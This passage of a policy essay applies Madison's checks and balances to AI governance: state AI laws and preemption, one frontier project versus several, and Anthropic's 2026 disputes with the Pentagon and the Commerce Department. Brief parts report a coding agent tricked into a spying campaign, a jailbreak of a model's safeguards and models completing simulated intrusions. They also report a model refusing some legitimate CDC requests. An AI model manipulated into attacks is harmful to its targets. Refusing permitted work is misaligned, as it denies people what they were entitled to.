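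Carey's reading fits the text of *Federalist 51*, but it only partly answers Kernell. The 34 senators who can sustain a president's veto against an encroachment by Congress can also sustain a veto of a just law. The two dangers also overlap in practice, since voters had elected the Virginia assembly that gathered legislative, executive and judicial power. Kernell has identified a real drawback of these checks, which are worth having mainly where an abuse of power would do much more harm than the loss of a good law.

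### People who did not count as an interest

A variety of interests protects people only if others need their support. The first census, in 1790, counted nearly 700,000 enslaved people among the country's 3.9 million inhabitants. They were a larger group than most of the interests Madison had in mind, but they couldn't vote, so no coalition had to include them. The Constitution counted three fifths of them when allotting House seats, which gave their owners' states more votes. Madison, who enslaved people himself, presented an early version of his argument about competing interests at the Convention, and used slavery as an example of what happens when a majority shares an interest in oppressing others.

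The double security had mixed results for them too, because a second government mainly protects people who have some influence over it. Southern states used their independence to protect slavery and later segregation, and it took national force to end both. But in the 1850s, several northern states passed laws to obstruct the federal Fugitive Slave Act.

### California and New York

States have acted on AI policy before Congress has. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The act also protects certain employees who report grave dangers, and companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, a similar law that allows 72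 hours for reporting an incident.

Both laws create legal duties that a state attorney general can enforce. They give the states much less than a veto, though, because neither requires a company to get the state's permission before releasing a model. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had already used their powers over charities to obtain concessions from OpenAI.

Having several enforcers also makes it more likely that one of them will act. If each of five states has a 30 percent chance of noticing and pursuing a violation, and they decide independently, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one will. A single federal regulator would need an 83 percent chance of acting to match them. But companies would also face more unjustified cases. If each of the five states has a 5 percent chance of pursuing a blameless company, that company has a 23 percent chance of facing at least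 one case. Fifty different sets of rules would also raise companies' compliance costs, even if every state enforced its own perfectly.

### The fight over preemption

A valid federal law overrides, or preempts, state laws that conflict with it. A 2025 budget bill in Congress would have used this power to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' federal funding. An executive order can direct federal officials, but it can't repeal a state law by itself.

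The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In October 2026, Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described a court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a bargain in a bill they had drafted together, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) explained that the draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, presumably including those in California and New York. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have had to undergo audits twice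 a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The bargain had some merit. An audit every six months could reveal more than what a company writes about itself. Developers also sell the same model in every state, so California's rules can affect people in other states, who had no say in them. Madison might have shared this concern, since he had wanted a national veto over state laws.

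But preemption would leave the federal government as the only enforcer. If a president told federal officials to spare a favored company, no state could take up the case under its own law. A small industry would also have only one legislature to persuade, which would worsen the problem of the organized minority. The three-year limit is a sensible safeguard because the states would regain their powers unless Congress acted again, though three years is a long time in this industry.

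Congress could instead set one national standard and let state attorneys general enforce it, as it did in the children's online privacy law of 1998. Companies would then have a single set of rules, and states could check the president as Bulman-Pozen describes. If the White House stopped enforcing the law, state attorneys general could still enforce it with authority from Congress.

The dispute was still unresolved in early December 2026. A draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico published in October, would also override some state laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' midterm victory, but thinks it could bring a federal standard.

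### One AI project or several

Governments face a similar choice about who should build frontier AI. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed that the United States and its allies conduct frontier training runs jointly, in partnership with companies. The partnership would begin with a pilot, grow gradually, absorb the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Members would join partly for access to advanced chips. Belfield argued that this could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than projects run by large technology companies or single countries alone.

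The best argument for a single project is security. Belfield noted in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, so none could be expected to stop criminal syndicates or disloyal insiders, let alone a capable state. If five companies each have a 4 percent chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 18 percent. A single project with four times one company's risk would have a 16 percent chance, which is still slightly lower. It would be a more attractive target, but a government could concentrate its best defenses there.

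A joint project would also stop its members from racing one another, which the companies have found hard to do themselves, but it would not stop a race with outsiders. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). An American-led project without China could easily make the race between them worse, because China would face a united effort backed by several governments. Belfield's plan leaves agreements with adversaries until last, so this danger would be greatest in the early years.

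The main objection to a single project is that it concentrates power. Anyone who captured it would control the strongest models and the people who understand them, and no competitor could match or inspect the work. People the project refused to serve would have nowhere else to go. An international project has some protection that a national one lacks, because several governments could resist a takeover, perhaps with the hardware vetoes that Aarne and Petrie describe.

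| | One national project | One international project | Several companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Very high, and one government can take control | High, but members can check one another if they have vetoes | Lower, though only a few companies are at the frontier |
| Racing | Stops at home but may intensify abroad | Stops among members, and entirely only if all rivals join | Continues at home and abroad |
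| Security | One organization to protect, with a state's help | One organization to protect, but with staff from many countries | Several organizations to protect, and thieves can pick the weakest |

Madison's double security suggests how to make an international project safer. Each member government would need the power to refuse dangerous uses, and each country's legislature and courts would need some control over how their government used that power. Otherwise, the presidents and prime ministers running the project could end up protecting one another. Requiring all this consent would slow the project down, and a member could delay a useful release to win an unrelated concession.

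Keeping several companies avoids much of this, but they are a weak version of Madison's "multiplicity of interests". According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of building a leading model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 every year, so fewer companies may be able to keep up. Those that remain would be easier for a government to pressure and could collude more easily.

### When more holders mean more attackers

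A variety of interests makes oppression less likely because passing an unjust law takes a majority. Someone with a sufficiently dangerous technology can act without anyone else's agreement. If one holder in 10,000 would use a capability to cause mass harm, ten holders will almost certainly not include such a person, but 100,000 will include ten on average. The other 99,990 make everyone safer only if they can prevent the attacks or limit the damage.

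Hacking shows how such a capability can spread. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into spying on about thirty organizations, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic could detect the campaign and cut off the attackers because it ran the model on its own service. A developer that has published a model's weights can't detect or cut off attackers who run the model on their own computers.

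Woodward and Rogoyski describe how British and American government evaluators tested one such model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. In one of ten attempts, it completed the whole intrusion into a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about twenty hours. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten, though they were tested without safeguards that ordinary customers would face. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack.

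Yet Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend open-weight models to smaller countries in case they lose access to American ones, as allied users did in June 2026. Publishing a model's weights protects these countries if a foreign government refuses them access, but it also gives criminals a better tool. This trade-off may be acceptable for hacking, because defenders can use the models too, and the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

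Giving many holders a capability would be a much worse tradeoff when defense against it is slow or impossible, as with designing a pathogen. In that case, it makes more sense to have few holders and many people with the power to inspect and refuse. A court, a state attorney general or a foreign government can veto a use of a model without having a copy of its weights.

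## Two disputes of 2026 between the US government and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government twice used national security law against Anthropic. The first dispute began when the company refused to give the military unrestricted use of its Claude models. In the second, the government ordered the company to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models. Both disputes show how much an AI company's power to refuse can constrain an executive with many legal powers.

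### The Pentagon's demand

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of their dispute with Anthropic is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out mostly undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms let military users analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

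These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put similar wording in all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI would make possible. If he is right about the law, a promise to act lawfully would leave the government free to conduct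 surveillance that Congress never considered. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the limits. The act lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

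Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth ordered the supply-chain label and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose four-page memo justified the label, emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

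### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth had used two laws that sound alike. Congress passed the older one, now section 3252 of the military code, in 2010 because it worried about attacks on defense technology bought from a global industry. The newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers government agencies more generally. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how it works.

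| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| How | By sabotaging a national security system, maliciously adding an unwanted function or otherwise subverting it | By sabotaging a product, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data or otherwise manipulating it |
| Warning to the supplier | Not required in advance, but Congress must receive notice | Required in advance, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
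| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result for Anthropic | Lin struck the label down on 27 August | The court upheld the exclusion 2–1 on 25 September |

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 label, which had been in force for about three weeks. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other label, so it stayed in force throughout the litigation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

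### Punishment for speaking, or for refusing?

Lin ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. Trump had called the company's employees "Leftwing nut jobs". Hegseth had denounced its arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written in his memo that the company's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, and no one at the Pentagon had treated them as a security risk.

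She also doubted that the government believed its own warning. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude as an essential product, which does not make sense if Claude might be sabotaged. By April the White House was discussing work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, which the National Security Agency was using, according to news reports.

The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, found no retaliation in the same events. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes them pointing out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and that the Pentagon had responded by giving it a large contract. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic finally refused the contract term,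 so the judges concluded that it had acted because of the refusal.

The majority has the better explanation of what set off the dispute. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that accepting the term would avoid the label, and he would have had little reason to make that offer if he mainly wanted to punish the company for its opinions. But the refused term explains only why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, not why the housing finance agency had to stop too, or why a company that sells boots to the army could not use Claude to answer customers' emails. Lin reviewed those broader orders, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's exclusion under the 2018 act. The two rulings therefore conflict less than their language suggests, though they disagree about why Hegseth applied the label.

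Lin also ruled that the Constitution required the government to hear Anthropic before acting. Michael's memo had warned that the company could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. But a deployed model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. The company could have explained this quickly if the government had asked, and in court the government stopped defending the memo's claim.

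The D.C. Circuit thought the lack of advance notice did no harm under the 2018 act. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Pentagon sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth declined to reconsider on 3 June, so the judges saw no reason to think an earlier hearing would have ended differently. His refusal in June is weak evidence for that conclusion, because by then he had publicly called his decision final and was defending it in two courts.

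Anthropic lost one of its main claims before Lin, the separation-of-powers argument that Trump's order to the agencies exceeded the president's authority. The company won on free speech, due process and the limits Congress had written into section 3252. That section does not let the secretary exclude a company from other agencies or forbid contractors to deal with it on unrelated work.

### What does "manipulate" mean?

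The case under the 2018 act depended largely on the meaning of one word. The majority read "manipulate" as skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow something, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. On this reading, a supplier that trains a model to decline certain tasks is manipulating its operation so as to deny a function. The supplier's motives are irrelevant, and the judges said they had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's were noble.

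Anthropic replied that it had no way to switch Claude off remotely. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use systems that stay "trapped in amber". This is a fair point about the future, since a military that depends on Claude will want the next version. But the Pentagon tests every new version before using it and could keep using the old one while it looks for another supplier. The government also conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect.

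Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deception. Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the record of Congress's deliberations also points to a narrower kind of threat than the dictionary definition the majority used.

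Two of Congress's wording choices in 2018 favor the majority. Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. But the majority's definition has almost no limit, because every software company arranges how its product operates and leaves some functions out. If all of them are potential supply-chain risks, only the secretary's judgment separates a trusted supplier from an excluded one. In Pettit's terms, contractors would then be subject to a power to interfere with few checks, even if no secretary ever used it again.

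Henderson said the company that replaced Anthropic could either agree to the secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. In an invented example, a supplier values one of its limits at 30 and would lose a contract worth 10 by insisting on it, so it insists. If insisting also carries a one in five chance of a designation that would destroy 200 of other business, the expected loss rises from 10 to 50 and the supplier gives in. The threat could therefore work even if the government never designated another company.

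On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Lin's ruling may not be final either, since Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was likely to appeal.

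Congress could settle the question sooner by amending the 2018 act, for example by replacing "any person" with "an adversary" or by requiring an intent to deceive. A president who wanted to keep the power could veto a standalone bill, so supporters would do better to put the change in a defense spending bill that the president needs.

### The case for each side

The Pentagon has good reasons for wanting control of its own tools. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (Salcedo 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*). The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that officials who answer to the president and the public should make decisions about war, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a danger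 even if it means no harm. AFPI filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit.

Some of the evidence supports this concern. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. No commander should have to call a company during an attack. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though Anthropic worked to fix the problem. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, an Anthropic executive reportedly questioned the contractor Palantir about Claude's role in the operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but officials could reasonably wonder what would happen next time. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's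 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down and causing an operation to fail.

Anthropic also had a good case, which did not depend on the company having any say over military operations. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. The company declined to supply its product for two purposes, explained why and offered to leave. Any business may do that, and it matters much less that nobody elected Anthropic's leaders when they are deciding only what their own company will sell. The government could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. Instead it called an American company a threat to national security and tried to make thousands of other firms stop dealing with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 if they remained in force.

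The best resolution would let the Pentagon choose suppliers who accept its terms and let a supplier refuse those terms without losing its unrelated business. Lin's orders come close to this. They left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude but prevented the government from punishing Anthropic beyond that.

The Pentagon says the law already limits the government's use of AI for large-scale surveillance of Americans, while Anthropic says the law is out of date. Neither argument settles who should decide whether the government may use AI this way. If Anthropic is right, Congress should update the law, since a limit in one supplier's contract no longer applies when the government changes suppliers. But Congress had little motive to do so in 2026 because the president's party controlled it.

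### Who could have stopped the Pentagon?

Anthropic could keep the Pentagon from using Claude for the two purposes, at least if the Pentagon honored its contract, but it could not stop the Pentagon from using other AI for them. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the safety terms OpenAI described were "safety theater", which may be unfair to OpenAI. In any case, a refusal by one of several suppliers is a weak veto, as the earlier calculation about duplicated control suggested.

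The courts could undo the punishment, and in one case did so within three weeks, but Congress had almost no way to undo it quickly. Section 3252 required Hegseth to inform its committees, and he did, but the label took effect without their approval. In the letters, he did not describe any less drastic measures he had considered, although the law allows exclusion only if no such measure is reasonably available.

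Anthropic's motive was unusually strong for a company. It said dropping the two limits would betray its founding purpose, and it may also have thought that customers and employees would value the stand. Its competitors had much less reason to help, because each stood to gain the business Anthropic lost. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists no brief from OpenAI or Google, though some of their employees filed one in their personal capacities.

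The broader industry did resist, for the reason Weingast's model predicts. Hegseth's order to contractors showed companies with no stake in Claude that they could be next. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. In the D.C. Circuit, groups as different as the ACLU, former military leaders and Catholic theologians filed fifteen briefs supporting Anthropic. A public rule against punishing critics gave them something to unite around. They could not compel the government to act, so the outcome still depended on a few judges.

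Those judges were independent in the way Madison intended, because nobody could fire them or cut their pay. Still, three of the four voted in line with the president who appointed them. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, who sided with him, and Joe Biden appointed Lin, who did not. Henderson is the exception, and National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* notes that George H. W. Bush, another Republican, appointed her. Four judges are too few to show a pattern, and the two courts were applying different laws.

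Anthropic was also strong enough to survive when many companies would not have. It could afford two lawsuits at once, most of its customers were outside government, and it had a model that federal agencies wanted. A small contractor that got most of its income from the Pentagon might have gone bankrupt before the first hearing. Lin's temporary order did much to protect Anthropic too, and the National Review article reported in April that the administration was complying with the order.

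The lawsuit narrowed the measures before the final rulings. Under questioning, the Justice Department said that the section 3252 label did not stop contractors from using Claude in work for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Hegseth had publicly announced the opposite. Having to explain an order to a judge can narrow it, because lawyers are reluctant to defend claims that the statute plainly does not support.

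### The June shutdown

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had put Fable 5 on general sale three days earlier. Because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, it shut both models down for everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) describes the order and the competing accounts of what led to it. Rozenshtein had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon case, but he is considerably more sympathetic to the government's legal position in this dispute.

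David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the government's version of events. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could get around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and that the flaw could make a cyberweapon work. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, the company refused, and the government reluctantly used export controls as a last resort.

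Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow jailbreak, which revealed a few minor software vulnerabilities. According to the company, the government had known about the vulnerabilities before Fable's release, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

Both accounts could be partly true. A jailbreak that exposes only minor vulnerabilities in a test may expose worse ones to someone who keeps trying. But if GPT-5.5 could do the same things, shutting down Fable alone would protect very little, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Hegseth's reaction didn't help the government's case. He wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out, when an official worried about a cyberweapon might have been expected to discuss that danger.

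The partner was reportedly Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. An investor loses money when a company it has backed must withdraw its best product, so Amazon had little financial reason to exaggerate the flaw. Amazon also sells cloud services to the government and has reason to stay on good terms with officials. If the reports are right, it raised the alarm about a major customer, which cloud providers usually have strong commercial reasons not to do. However, reporting a flaw is a much smaller step than asking for a shutdown, and Amazon no longer controlled what officials did with the information once they had it.

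### How far do export controls reach?

The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces under a 2018 law. The regulations cover technical information as well as goods. Under their "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can also send a company a letter that imposes a license requirement immediately, without public comment. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

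The legal argument is stronger for some parts of the order than for others.

| What the government might control | How well the law fits | Whom it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Well, since the weights are the technology | Foreign employees who can reach the weights, but not ordinary users |
| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Arguably, if they count as information needed to develop or use controlled items | Foreign users who can get past the safeguards |
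| Any use of the model | Poorly, since export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software | All foreign users |

Anthropic described an order of the broadest kind. To defend it, the government would probably have to show that the safeguards were too weak to keep dangerous answers from foreign users, which was the fact in dispute. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely, so it evidently thought the existing law had a gap.

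Even a weak legal basis was enough to shut the models down, because the order took effect before anyone could contest its legality. The 2018 export law also exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, one of the laws Lin used against the Pentagon, so a company has fewer grounds to challenge them.

Both sides wanted a quick settlement. Anthropic was losing business, and a long ban could have reduced confidence in the whole American AI industry. The government later lifted the order, and by November the public could use a successor model, Fable 5.2.

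### Power without a referee

In June the Commerce Department could block the model within hours and keep it blocked until the department changed its mind. Anthropic had no comparable power. It could refuse a request to withdraw the model, as Sacks says it did, but that only led the government to issue an order.

The government had a legitimate motive, because somebody has to be able to stop the sale of a dangerous model, and the developer profits from keeping it on the market. It also had a possible improper motive, since it was still fighting Anthropic in two courts. Outsiders could not tell which mattered more, or whether Anthropic kept Fable on sale because the flaw was minor or because withdrawing the model was expensive.

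No independent party decided between the government and Anthropic. The Commerce Department and its AI testing center both answer to the president. Anthropic was judging its own safeguards. Amazon had evidence but also interests on both sides. The dispute became a contest over which side could hurt the other more, although a few competent testers might have answered the technical question over a weekend.

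The government was much stronger in that contest because it could draw on so many laws. Within four months it had threatened to compel Anthropic's services, excluded the company from defense work under two procurement statutes, ordered civilian agencies to drop it and used export controls to stop its newest products. Justice Gorsuch had worried in *Slaughter* about several agencies acting together against one business, and now they had done so. Each statute may be reasonable by itself. Congress gave these powers to different officials for different purposes, but one president directs all those officials.

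The company's strength came mainly from the number of people who depended on it. Shutting down a model that millions of people use angers customers, allies and investors, so the political damage to the government grows each day the shutdown lasts. A smaller developer would have had less of this protection. It is a form of what Galbraith called countervailing power, and it depends on a company's importance, whether or not the company is right.

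### Putting a judge or a tester in between

Days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived, Amodei published an essay asking for a law that would let the government stop dangerous models. As Rozenshtein describes the proposal, officials could act if an outside assessment found a frontier model's risks unacceptable. Amodei also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". In June the government used this kind of power without the assessment or the protection.

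His proposal would divide the decision between an assessor, who would establish what the model can do, and the government, which would decide whether to act. This would have helped in June, because officials could not have relied on a private demonstration that the public never saw, and Anthropic could not have dismissed the flaw on its own word. As with auditors and regulators, how well this worked would depend largely on whether the company or the president could replace the assessors.

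Anthropic later circulated a draft bill in Congress that relies on a court instead, and Politico published it on 16 October. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Evaluators would not need a license. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic admitted that the clause on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

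| | June export order | Amodei's essay | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who establishes the facts | The Commerce Department | An outside assessor | Unlicensed evaluators and, in a dispute, a court |
| Who can block the model | The Commerce Department | The government | The government, if a court agrees |
| What it must show | No published standard | Unacceptable risk | Imminent catastrophic risk |
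| If nobody acts | The model stays off | The model stays on sale | The model stays on sale |

Courts are the most independent arbiters available. Judges keep their jobs whichever side wins, and Lin's ruling shows that they can test a security claim against the evidence. They are less well equipped to assess a jailbreak, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling shows that some readily defer to the executive. If evaluators don't need a license, the government also has a harder time disqualifying them, but this protects even those who are incompetent or too friendly to the company.

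The critics are right that the bill's standard is too high for an emergency. It could prevent action against a flaw that is serious but not catastrophic, or a catastrophe that is likely but not imminent. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model on sale for another week would do 50 units of harm, and that wrongly withdrawing a safe one for a week would do 1. Withdrawal is then justified if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. A court that demanded proof of an imminent catastrophe would leave the model on sale at 2 percent, and probably at 30 percent. The developer that wrote the standard also has a commercial interest in it, since a high bar protects its sales as well as its rights.

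But an official who can shut a model down on a 2 percent suspicion can find grounds to act against any company that has annoyed the president. Congress could let the government suspend a model for a few days on modest evidence, give an independent assessor immediate access, and end the suspension automatically unless a judge extended it on stronger proof. The government could not issue a second order on the same evidence. This would take a dangerous model off the market quickly, while a vindictive order would expire unless the government could persuade an independent judge.

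Such a law would protect developers only if officials could not bypass it. When the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs, the administration turned to other trade laws. If Congress created a careful procedure for blocking models but left the export regulations unchanged, an official who expected to lose in court could send another letter under those regulations. Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to take a model off the American market and limit the export law to what actually goes abroad.
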